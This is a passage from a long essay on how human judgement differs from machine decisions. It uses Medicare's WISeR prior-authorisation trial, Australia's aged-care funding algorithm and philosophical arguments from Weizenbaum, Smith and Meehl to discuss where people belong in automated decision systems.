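# Human judgement and machine decisions: what the difference means for AI ethics and system design

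## What is at issue when a machine decides

Governments, hospitals, banks and armies use software to help make decisions that only people once made, such as who receives a benefit, which scan needs a second look and what counts as a target. Many writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence hold that such decisions call for judgement, and that people judge while machines only calculate. In this debate, judgement means deciding what to believe or do in a particular case when no rule settles it, and answering for the result. Writers disagree about what else judgement requires, whether a machine could have it, and which decisions need it. Their answers affect which decisions a machine should be allowed to make and where designers should put a person in the system.

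One example is a trial that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has run in six states since January 2026. In the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use software to check doctors' requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the trial, wants automatic approval wherever possible. But according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, no company may refuse a request by technology alone, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Suppose a surgeon asks to operate on a patient's knee and the software flags the request as failing Medicare's criteria. A clinician at the company reviews the file and can either confirm the refusal or approve the operation.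 Approving it would be an override, which is a person's final decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Her employer has a financial interest in her decision. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns a share of the savings from each valid refusal and forfeits it if the patient or doctor wins an appeal.

Australia chose nearly the opposite arrangement for home care. An assessor interviews an older person and records the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns them into one of eight funding levels, worth about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year. The government removed the assessor's power to change the result in order to treat thousands of people consistently, as Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains. A result one level too low can cost a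 person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. He asked for a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

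Some philosophers object even to using the word "decision" for what software does. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines execute processes and do not decide or choose anything. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the word for any output of a process, including a score or a recommendation. This less demanding sense is enough to describe both cases without assuming an answer to whether machines really decide.

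### Four kinds of difference

Anne Ruston, the Australian opposition's health spokeswoman, objected to the home-care algorithm, arguing that technology "must never replace professional judgement" (Orange City Life, *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). Saying "never" requires an argument, and at least four are available. Each rests on a different claim about how people and machines differ: in ability, in understanding, in what they have at stake, or in standing.

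Comparing ability means finding out who gets more cases right. To compare assessors with the algorithm, researchers would have to assess many people, record the care they then received, and check how they fared. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had done this; the scoring is based on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers implies. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct either. It is therefore unknown whether assessors with the power to override the algorithm would place people better than it does. Even a measured gap in ability would justify letting the more accurate party decide only provisionally, with a new comparison whenever the software changes. The gap can close or reverse, and it can differ between groups of patients, so it cannot justify a rule that a machine must never decide.

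Understanding a situation means grasping its significance and context. Wood and Rebera give the example of a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy combatant as a legitimate target but misses that he is bathing, which might stop a human soldier from firing. They place human sensitivity to such facts in Aristotle's tradition of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. They argue that no one can reduce this ability to rules, because otherwise engineers would already have built those rules into the machine.

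That argument shows at most that nobody can write the sensitivity down, and machine-learning systems pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, as Wood and Rebera explain when they describe why such systems are opaque. Their second point is stronger. They argue that no training could cover every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, though no officer's training covers every factor either. If machines do handle factors outside their training worse than people do, that supports leaving routine cases to machines and unusual ones to people. Much then depends on why understanding matters. If it matters only because it yields better answers in unusual cases, it is a form of ability, and tests on those cases would reveal it. But if a patient is owed a decision by someone who understands her situation, even when the answer would be the same, tests of accuracy are irrelevant to that claim.

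A decider has a stake when it cares about the result or has to live with it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls calculation without such a stake "reckoning", and denies that it amounts to judgement. The WISeR software loses nothing if the patient cannot walk. But the clinician does not have to live with the knee either, and her employer has a stake in refusing treatment, which is why CMS audits the companies' decisions and takes back payments after successful appeals. The argument from stake therefore supports relying on people who care about the right thing, rather than on people in general. It may be a better argument for giving the patient more say than for adding another official. The software would gain a stake only if it had something of its own to lose, which greater accuracy would not give it.

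To have standing is to be answerable to others, as someone who can owe them reasons and whom they can blame, sue or vote out. When the Ombudsman opened his inquiry, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) insisted that responsibility stays with the public institutions that design and run such systems. Wood and Rebera argue more generally that a machine may be more reliable than a person at a task and still less suited to it overall, because it can take over the functions of a role but not the responsibility that goes with it. Greater accuracy does not give a machine that responsibility, so the gap in standing between people and machines may never close.

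Standing requires less than its defenders sometimes suppose. Somebody must answer for the refusal of a knee operation, but a person need not make each refusal. A minister, for example, can answer for refusals made by an algorithm. Standing does rule out any arrangement that leaves a harm for which no person can fairly answer, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

An Australian bill shows why it is useful to keep these claims separate. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the bill would let computer systems in the national disability insurance scheme make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Someone who cares only about ability will want to see the error rates. Someone who cares about understanding or stake will reply that legislation cannot make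 it true that a computer has formed a state of mind. A statute can change who has standing, however, because law can settle who answers for a result and who may contest it. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, attacked the bill on this last ground, arguing that it would make an automated decision harder to review.

### The places a person can occupy

Whichever difference matters, a designer still has to choose the person's place in the process. A human in the loop must act on a machine's output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the machine acts by itself, and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Their test is whether the process still produces a decision when the person is removed. An older scale of automation gave adjacent levels to a computer that acts if the operator approves and a computer that acts unless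 the operator vetoes within a set time. If the operator falls asleep, the first computer does nothing and the second goes ahead. On this account, someone whose signature is required is a human in the loop, however routine the signing.

In WISeR, a clinician reviews refusals, but where approvals are automatic, nobody reviews them. A mistaken approval may therefore go unnoticed until an audit. This design reflects a judgement that a mistaken refusal is worse than a mistaken approval.

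People can also set limits before the machine runs. Medicare's coverage criteria come from statutes, regulations and formal coverage decisions, and the companies may not change them. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, nobody can intervene in time, but someone can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count such limits as human involvement only if people revisit them in light of how the system behaves. Otherwise, they treat them as ordinary design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate results.

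Other people can review decisions after they are made. An auditor looks for patterns and corrects future decisions, while an appeal reopens a single case. WISeR allows unlimited resubmissions, a discussion between clinicians on request, and the usual Medicare appeals once a claim has been denied. Appeals help only those who bring them, and Australian applicants often do not know the reasoning behind their score. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026, but that number is a poor measure of how many results were wrong.

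*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates human control in the loop as the strongest and slowest kind, but warns that it tends to become rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions grows. It says people over the loop can cover far more decisions but learn of individual harm late. It recommends combining these arrangements according to what is at stake. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further and says that signing off by habit provides no oversight.

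Giving a person a place in the process does not guarantee that their judgement affects the result. The Australian algorithm cannot run without the assessor's interview, so she is a necessary part of the whole process by Baum and Laux's test, but she has no say over the result. Australia's unemployment benefits system cancelled payments without the human judgement the law required. From 2022, officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody added that step to the software, which went on cancelling them automatically. The Ombudsman found that officials did not exercise the discretion either, as reported in iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The error came to light in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on another matter raised it, but the cancellations continued until July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions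 Breached Law for Thousands* puts the number of people affected at 9,642.

The term "human in the loop" is used in different ways, which makes claims about "the loop" hard to compare. Computer scientists also use it for a person who labels training examples, even though that person may never see a live decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows European guidelines from 2019 in adding a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system even when it runs autonomously.

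### Deference and deferral

Deference is when a person adopts a machine's answer because the machine gave it. Despite the similar name, deferral is when a machine passes a case to a person instead of answering it.

In the knee case, deferral and deference can happen within minutes of each other. Deferral occurs when the software passes the request to the clinician instead of approving it. Deference occurs when the clinician sees the flag, assumes that the software has checked the criteria properly, and signs. Had she read the surgeon's notes and concluded for herself that the operation fell outside the rules, she would have agreed with the software without deferring to it. Her signature is the same either way, so a record of signatures cannot show how much judgement anyone exercised. Baum and Laux similarly observe that two people in identical causal positions may differ in whether they form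 their views independently of the system or through it.

Patients defer to doctors with good reason, and a clinician may have good reason to defer to a tool that she knows outperforms her on some question. Her deference becomes automation bias when she follows the tool's recommendation against her own correct judgement or against other evidence in front of her. Designing a machine to defer to a person carries a separate risk. The machine can pass on only the cases that something in its design marks as doubtful, so its confident mistakes never reach the person.

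### Machine ethics

Designers could also try to build machines that take moral considerations into account, a project called machine ethics. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as ethics for machines as subjects, in contrast with ethics for the human use of machines as objects. The rule that a clinician must review every WISeR refusal belongs to the second kind, because it binds the companies and the software need not represent it. Engineers would be practising machine ethics if they built the software to weigh the pain a delay would cause a patient against the risk of a needless operation.

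*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build such machines, lists the reasons people give for trying. One is that autonomous machines will affect people whether or not they have moral constraints. Another is that forbidding them to act can also do harm, for example by allowing road accidents that self-driving cars might prevent. Some researchers also hope to understand ethical theory better by implementing it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of the field's founders, add that designers could leave out biases that people evolved to have, so machines might be taught to behave more ethically than we do. They also argue that a machine should not operate autonomously where there is no consensus on what it ought to do. An algorithm that rations home care may not meet that standard, since the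 department and the Ombudsman disagree about how far consistency should yield to one person's interests.

Sceptics reply that machine ethics shifts between two aims. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that a consistent notion of machine ethics exists. Weak versions count as "having an ethics" something that would not normally suffice, such as behaviour without reflection, and strong versions describe moral agents that may not exist. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) argues that artificial entities lack internal mental states and so are not moral agents. The objection is serious for anyone who wants machines to bear responsibility. It matters much less to an engineer who wants the software to wrongly refuse fewer operations, because that aim concerns ability and requires no claim about agency.

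### Four positions

Some people would reserve certain decisions for humans because they believe those decisions require understanding, commitment or accountability that machines lack, however accurate they become. Others would defer to whichever decides better, human or machine, because they believe the people affected are owed the most accurate decision available. A third group would leave prediction to machines and keep for people the choices that predictions do not settle. A fourth group distrusts the "human in the loop" as a safeguard. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase makes systems seem safe while hiding what the person actually does.

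## The case for reserving judgement to people

Writers who would reserve certain decisions for people disagree about what machines lack, but their arguments share a structure:

1. Judgement requires a certain feature, such as caring about the result.
2. Machines lack that feature.
3. Some decisions require judgement.
4. Therefore, people should not hand those decisions to machines.

If machines lack some feature of human judgement, it follows that judgement should be reserved to people only if correct answers are not enough, or if a machine without that feature will eventually give wrong ones. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that correct answers are not enough.

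### Tasks that demand wisdom

In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Angus (1979) explains in *Wisdom and Machines* that he chose a non-directive style of therapy because the patient supplies the context, so the program needed no knowledge about the world. Enthusiasts nevertheless hailed it as the beginning of electronic therapy for patients who could not find a therapist. Their reaction astounded Weizenbaum, who set out to explain it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

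Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). In a passage reproduced in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. He objected that computers would reach them on grounds that no human being should accept. He therefore saw the limits on what computers should do as ethical, and concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

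Weizenbaum gave two reasons for reserving judgement to people. The first was that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, which would no longer apply if somebody found out. The second was that a computer's grounds for a decision are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, which would still apply however much computers improved.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took Weizenbaum's book to claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having claimed this. He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but thought that it would learn about the world through experiences unlike a person's and would remain alien to some human affairs. McCarthy also saw nothing wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders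 too, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients treated by computers would come to regard themselves as mere objects.

Weizenbaum's claim about patients is a prediction that researchers could test. He supported it by comparing computer therapy to surgery. After years of cutting and sewing, he wrote, many surgeons come to see everyone as an object, including themselves. But surgeons are people, so the comparison also suggests that having a human in charge does not protect patients from being treated as objects.

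### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from reckoning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith thinks that both the logic programs of early AI and today's learning systems only reckon, meaning that they manipulate representations without any commitment to whether the world matches them.

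Smith illustrates the difference in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. If a cup of coffee on his desk seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because cups do not do that. He treats his perceptions as answerable to the world and can reject them when they conflict with what he knows to be possible. A system with judgement must also care whether it is right, or "give a damn", a phrase Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland, and it must be vulnerable to real threats.

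Judgement in this sense extends to the categories people use to describe a situation. Smith calls sorting the world into objects, properties and relations "registering" it, and holds that no set of categories suits every purpose. Suppose a Medicare patient's file records that she declined physiotherapy before asking for a knee operation. A reviewer with judgement might notice that she lives three hours from the nearest physiotherapist, so "declined" misdescribes what happened. Smith's own example is childcare. Parents prefer to leave an adult in charge because no list of instructions covers everything that matters, and a child who let a catastrophe happen could still protest that she did everything they said.

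Smith sees no way for current approaches to AI to produce judgement, though he does not claim that only humans could ever have it. *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (Pamuk, 2023) reports his view that, until some approach does produce it, people should use AI only if they will take responsibility for every categorisation, inferential step and piece of data. If taking responsibility means checking each step, nobody could use a large neural network even to read X-rays, a task for which Smith considers such systems well suited. A hospital could meet the condition if it only had to answer for the result, much as it does for drugs whose chemistry its doctors have never checked.

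In MIT Sloan Management Review, Christine Moser, Frank den Hond and Dirk Lindebaum apply the distinction to organisations. When companies let software assess job applicants or execute financial transactions, they argue, calculation gradually replaces judgement, and people ask what result the calculation gives instead of what is right. They think judgement draws on imagination and empathy as well as reasoning, and so has a moral dimension that calculation lacks. Their concern is plausible, but it applies to more than AI. A personnel department that ranks applicants by adding up points for qualifications has already replaced judgement with calculation, even if a clerk does the sums. Pamuk notes more generally that this trend began long before machine learning, which makes it hard to say how much of it AI causes.

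### Moral perception without rules

The practical-wisdom view holds that human judgement differs from machine decisions in how a good person sees a situation. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*, in which Cephalus treats justice as little more than telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies that returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad would obey this rule but would plainly be wrong. Adding an exception for mad friends would require someone to decide who counts as mad, and any rule for deciding that would also need interpreting. Aristotle concluded that people learn when and how to apply moral rules through long practice, and that this know-how does not reduce to further rules.

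Wood and Rebera draw on a modern version of this view, associated with the philosopher John McDowell. On this account, a virtuous person acts without consulting a rule and has the appropriate feelings about what she does. Even experienced people sometimes cannot see what to do and have to reason from rules, but this is the exception.

Wood and Rebera argue that people of good character and trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly in serious decisions if they know enough about what the systems do. In one of their examples, software flags a man as a threat, and a person reviewing the footage sees that he is unarmed. They also describe judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, an army or hospital that asks its staff to judge every output may leave them with less judgement for the cases where it matters.

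### The whole person

The Catholic Church sets out its own version of the argument in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education. The Church objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. AI researchers define intelligence by function, as the ability to produce appropriate responses by whatever means. In the Church's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. The note draws on Thomas Aquinas's distinction between step-by-step reasoning and the intuitive grasp of truth on which reasoning depends.

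The note is cautious about moral ability, claiming that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". It is firmer about agency, saying that only human beings are truly moral agents because only they make decisions freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, whereas people can also decide in their hearts. Francis and Weizenbaum both pointed to a difference that ordinary language does not mark, but Weizenbaum used "choosing" and "deciding" the other way round. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he thought that a programmer could automate deciding and that choosing was what made people human.

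The Vatican's note also states that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. An unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else, so a machine that outperformed every doctor would not lower the worth of doctors. But dignity alone cannot determine who should make a decision, because the unconscious patient has full dignity and cannot decide anything. The note's case for human decisions therefore rests mainly on conscience and responsibility. The note requires that human decision-makers keep ultimate responsibility and that someone be accountable for the use of AI at each stage.

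Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* describes *Antiqua et Nova* as laying the ethical groundwork and the encyclical as giving the subject the full authority of Catholic social teaching. That authority matters to Catholics, but people outside the Church may reject what the 2025 note says about the soul and still accept that a machine cannot bear responsibility.

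### How demanding is judgement?

Angus complained that Weizenbaum criticised calculation at length without explaining what judgement is. Weizenbaum stressed that human thought is rooted in context and experience. Angus replied that people must sometimes step outside the context they inherited and criticise it, and that Weizenbaum had not explained how they could.

Pamuk argues that Smith sets a standard of judgement that people often fail to meet. Smith accepts that it is an ideal and that much public debate falls short of it, but he takes people's complaints as a sign that they have not forgotten it. This does not reassure Pamuk, who thinks that if people often fail to exercise judgement, their capacity for it is a weak reason for always keeping a human in the loop. She wants to know how often people exercise it well, and whether more harm follows when they fail or when a machine decides.

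Smith could reply that parents sensibly leave children with adults even though some adults are careless. But parents do so because adults usually look after children better than other children would. Anyone who prefers people to machines for the same reason has to check whether people do the job better.

Pamuk also suspects that people redefine intelligence whenever machines catch up. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, observers took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius. Once machines could calculate, many came to think of calculation as mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence as abstract thinking, problem solving, adaptability and the capacity to learn, all of which AI now displays to an impressive degree. The charge of redefinition is a better objection to claims about intelligence than to claims about judgement, because people expected judges to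 care about justice long before computers existed.

A more serious problem is that the meaning of "judgement" can change partway through the argument. If judgement only means settling a particular case that no rule settles, then many decisions require it. But it is not obvious that settling such a case requires commitment to the world as a whole, or having something to lose. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, would deny that it does. Pamuk points out that, on their view, finding the right action is a matter of calculation, which a machine with enough data might do better than a person. A defender of Smith has to show that a Medicare reviewer needs judgement in this more demanding sense to do her job properly, and cannot show it just by defining the word to include commitment.

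### Can machines learn what nobody can write down?

The practical-wisdom argument faces a different difficulty, because machines no longer depend on rules that somebody wrote down.

Some researchers still try to write formal rules for virtue. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) presents an initial theory of virtue in a formal logical language, defining emotions partly in terms of utility functions, which assign numbers to how good outcomes are. The paper leaves open where those functions come from, and its model does not account for uncertainty. Its researchers had not yet applied the theory to realistic cases. These gaps are consistent with the view that virtue resists formal rules.

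Others agree that nobody can write practical wisdom down, and they conclude that machines should learn it. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues from Aristotle that practical wisdom comes only through experience, so engineers cannot program it in advance and must rely on machine learning. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) recommends learning from the bottom up because nobody can define a rule for every situation. Researchers have been linking virtue ethics to neural networks since at least 2003, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023). Aristotle said that no young man has practical wisdom, and these researchers take a similar view of a new machine, which they think lacks wisdom because it lacks experience.

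Whether the original argument holds depends on what "uncodifiable" means. It may mean that nobody can state moral principles that give the right answer in every case. That is probably true, but a neural network could still give right answers, because it does not need to contain such principles. The only rules it follows are its program's instructions for adding and multiplying numbers, and none of these states a moral principle. "Uncodifiable" may instead mean that no computation could produce the right answers. That would rule out neural networks, but the story of the borrowed weapon does not support so strong a claim. The story shows that a short list of rules will fail, which is a reason to try learning from examples.

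A system that learns from examples still depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose the examples and say which answers were right. If no rule identifies the right answers, engineers must identify people who judge well and rely on them. A system trained on the decisions of hurried reviewers will learn to decide as they do. The practical-wisdom view may therefore be right that wisdom has to come from wise people, but wrong that they can never pass it on to a machine.

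Smith's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he had learning systems in mind from the start. He praises them for keeping details that verbal descriptions leave out, but he thinks they cannot question the categories in which their data arrive. Researchers could test part of this claim by giving a model files with misleading categories, like that of the patient who "declined" physiotherapy, and checking whether it flags them. If models reliably passed such tests, Smith could still say that they did not care whether they were right. But he would then have to explain why this should matter to a patient if it no longer made a detectable difference to the answers.

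In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican also argues that machine learning is fundamentally unlike human development, which involves a body, emotions and a personal history. AI learns from records of human experience, and reading about an illness is not the same as having one. It is less clear that good decisions depend on this difference. Hospitals do not require knee surgeons to have had knee problems themselves, but they do expect them to listen to patients who have. Researchers could also investigate how well a machine could learn from what patients report.

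### Which decisions need judgement?

Smith fears that people will give machines tasks that require judgement, but he does not say how to recognise those tasks. Pamuk regards this as a gap in Smith's argument. Much of the reasoning that people do at work already resembles reckoning, and more of it may seem like reckoning once machines do it well.

Pamuk finds a possible answer in Coeckelbergh's *The Political Philosophy of AI*, which treats technology as inherently political. Coeckelbergh draws on Hannah Arendt, for whom judgement involves imagining how a shared world looks from other people's points of view. In this tradition, people develop judgement by engaging in politics with fellow citizens. Pamuk suggests, though Coeckelbergh does not say so himself, that political decisions need judgement while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones.

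How much Australia should spend on home care is clearly a political question, and how far an applicant can walk is a technical one. But the designers of the home-care algorithm also have to decide how much a risk of falling should count compared with an inability to cook. That looks like a technical setting, but it is a choice about whose needs matter most. Coeckelbergh thinks that issues about AI are almost always political, and Pamuk concludes that, on this view, most or all decisions involving AI would need judgement. The distinction between political and technical questions would then give a government little help in deciding what to automate.

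If a decision needs judgement because it is political, citizens or their representatives have the best claim to make it. A clinician who works for a Medicare contractor does not represent them. This argument therefore supports public debate about the criteria for refusing an operation more strongly than it supports having a clinician review each refusal.

### When the person judges badly

Even when a decision clearly needs judgement, giving it to a person is an improvement only if that person exercises some. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, raised this objection soon after the book appeared. He took Weizenbaum to argue that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems, and that it is therefore wrong to make computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan replied that, taken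 to its extreme, this argument makes even the worst human decision-maker better qualified than the best possible program.

Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, also doubted that treating someone as less than a whole person is always wrong. Treating voters as anonymous, for example, is desirable in an election. Australia's health department could similarly defend its home-care formula by arguing that it does not favour applicants whom the assessor likes. This defence works only if what the formula ignores is irrelevant, as a voter's character is to how much her vote counts. But an older person's unusual circumstances may determine how much care she needs.

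Buchanan preferred to ask what makes a program dangerous. He thought programs were more dangerous in the hands of poor managers than of competent ones, who understand the basis for a program's decisions and are able and willing to override them. A program is less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can display its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Unlike a ban, this approach gives engineers something to work on. But it is hard to apply to today's opaque systems, because a manager often cannot find out the basis for a system's outputs.

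Pamuk argues that removing the human decision-maker might sometimes leave people better off, even where a decision seems to require judgement, because machines are not wilfully cruel or self-interested, at least for now. She would compare how likely people and machines are to make mistakes, and how serious those mistakes would be. She admits that framing the question this way may itself be an example of the calculating habit that Smith fears.

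Weizenbaum would object that correct answers are not enough. He compared computers that make judicial decisions to sophisticated coin-flippers. A defendant convicted on a coin toss has a legitimate complaint even if she is guilty. But an accurate system, unlike a coin, is not right merely by luck. The comparison therefore gives more support to requiring courts to explain their decisions than to excluding machines from making or informing them. To exclude machines altogether, Weizenbaum would also have to claim that it matters whether the decision-maker acts for the right reasons.

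The other versions need less support because, unlike Weizenbaum's, they do not forbid giving certain tasks to machines. The Vatican's note requires human responsibility for decisions made with AI, and Wood and Rebera require well-trained users. Smith's condition, on its more practical reading, requires people to answer for the systems they use. All of these would let a machine do much of the work, provided that someone with judgement decided to rely on it and accepts responsibility for the result.

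### Should engineers build moral machines?

If machines cannot exercise judgement, giving them moral reasoning might encourage people to trust them with decisions that machines should not make. Machine ethicists usually reply that machines will face moral situations anyway. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged that reply in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), to which Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson responded. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons for building artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots with moral reasoning capabilities. These reasons included preventing harm, earning public trust and reasoning about morality better than people do. They found all of them inadequate and argued that commercial development of such robots should stop until someone offers better reasons.

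Those who would reserve judgement to people answer the argument from harm by saying that preventing harm is often just a matter of safety. A car can brake for a child without assessing the value of the child's life. They also distinguish between working in a morally charged setting and having a moral role there. A machine can lift patients in a hospital without deciding which patient to treat first.

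Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They argued that engineers will have to give robots moral skills as robots enter richer social settings. They also thought it was a mistake to argue for or against such machines in general, and that the useful question is which kinds are appropriate in which contexts and for what purposes.

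Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger argument when people can settle the moral question in advance. Medicare's managers could decide how much risk of a needless operation to accept in order to spare patients a painful delay, then set the software's threshold accordingly. The software would need no moral reasoning, and the managers could answer for the choice.

A robot that looks after an elderly man at home is a harder case. Suppose he refuses his medicine and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. The right response may depend on which medicine it is, how clearly he is thinking and what he and his daughter have already agreed. If moral perception cannot be written down as rules, the designers' instructions will not cover every such request. The practical-wisdom view, which seemed to count against moral machines, here gives Formosa and Ryan a reason to favour building some moral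 sensitivity into the robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the robot should not have this role at all, or that it should call a nurse whenever he refuses. Calling a nurse avoids leaving the decision to the robot, but it takes up the nurse's time, reduces the man's privacy and works only if a nurse is available.

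## The case for deferring to machines that decide better

Requiring a human to make a decision can harm the people it affects. Suppose 1,000 Medicare patients have a sound case for a knee operation. Clinicians would wrongly refuse 60 of them, while software working alone would wrongly refuse 40. Requiring clinicians to decide would then leave 20 more people in pain. Those who favour deferring to the better decision-maker ask how these 20 people benefit from having a human decide. If the only benefit is that a human made the decision, most of them would presumably prefer the operation.

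The argument holds even if the software doesn't understand knees or care about patients. But it assumes that people agree on what counts as a mistake, that the machine's mistakes are no graver than the clinicians', and that patients have no claim to a human decision for its own sake, which is a separate dispute. Researchers began collecting evidence on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes long before any hospital or court used AI.

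### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, based on lectures he gave in 1947. Psychologists of the time disagreed about whether to treat each patient as a unique case or as one of a class that obeys general laws. Meehl turned this disagreement into a testable question: does a clinician who weighs up information about a patient in her head predict better or worse than a formula that combines it mechanically? The formula could be as simple as a table showing how often patients with similar records had relapsed.

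About twenty such comparisons existed by then, and they mostly favoured the formulas. In one, psychiatric staff and a formula each predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy, and the formula did markedly better. Its inputs were rather vague impressions of the kind that the staff formed every day, so the formula was better at combining what people had perceived. This matters for the practical-wisdom view, which treats seeing what a situation calls for as a single skill. That skill may combine noticing, which people do well, with weighing, which they do less well than they think.

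In a 1996 preface, Meehl wrote that "not more than 5 percent" of 136 studies from many fields had found the clinician more accurate, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He was relying on an analysis that William Grove and colleagues later published as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), but its results were less one-sided than his summary. Formulas did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the method of counting, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the others, the two performed about equally well. Equal accuracy still supports using the formula, because it costs less than a psychologist's time, but it does not show that patients are worse off when a psychologist decides.

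### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a usually reliable formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves this out, so she can confidently predict that he will stay at home. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that a broken leg is an objective fact with an obvious bearing on going out. Mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence against a formula, so Meehl thought they could rarely justify ignoring one.

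The patient whose file records that she "declined" physiotherapy lives three hours from the nearest physiotherapist. Her case is close to Meehl's broken-leg example, because a reviewer can check the distance and it plainly changes what the record means. A reviewer's feeling that the surgeon writes like a careful man is much weaker evidence.

To improve on accurate software, a reviewer must be good at spotting broken legs. Suppose the software's recommendation is right in 80 cases out of 100, and she overrides it in 20. If she picked those 20 at random, she would correct about 4 mistakes and introduce about 16. To break even, she needs half her overrides to fall on the software's mistakes. If the software improves until it is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who still overrides it 20 times will at best correct all 5 of its mistakes and introduce 15 new ones. An institution that upgrades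 its software without changing its reviewers' habits could therefore end up with worse decisions than the software would make by itself.

The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If wrongly refusing an operation does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one, overturning a refusal is worthwhile when the chance that it was wrong is greater than one in eleven. A reviewer can be wrong about most of the refusals she overturns and still help patients on balance. Medicare's decision to have clinicians review refusals but not automatic approvals therefore makes sense even if everything Meehl said about accuracy is true.

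### Simple sums

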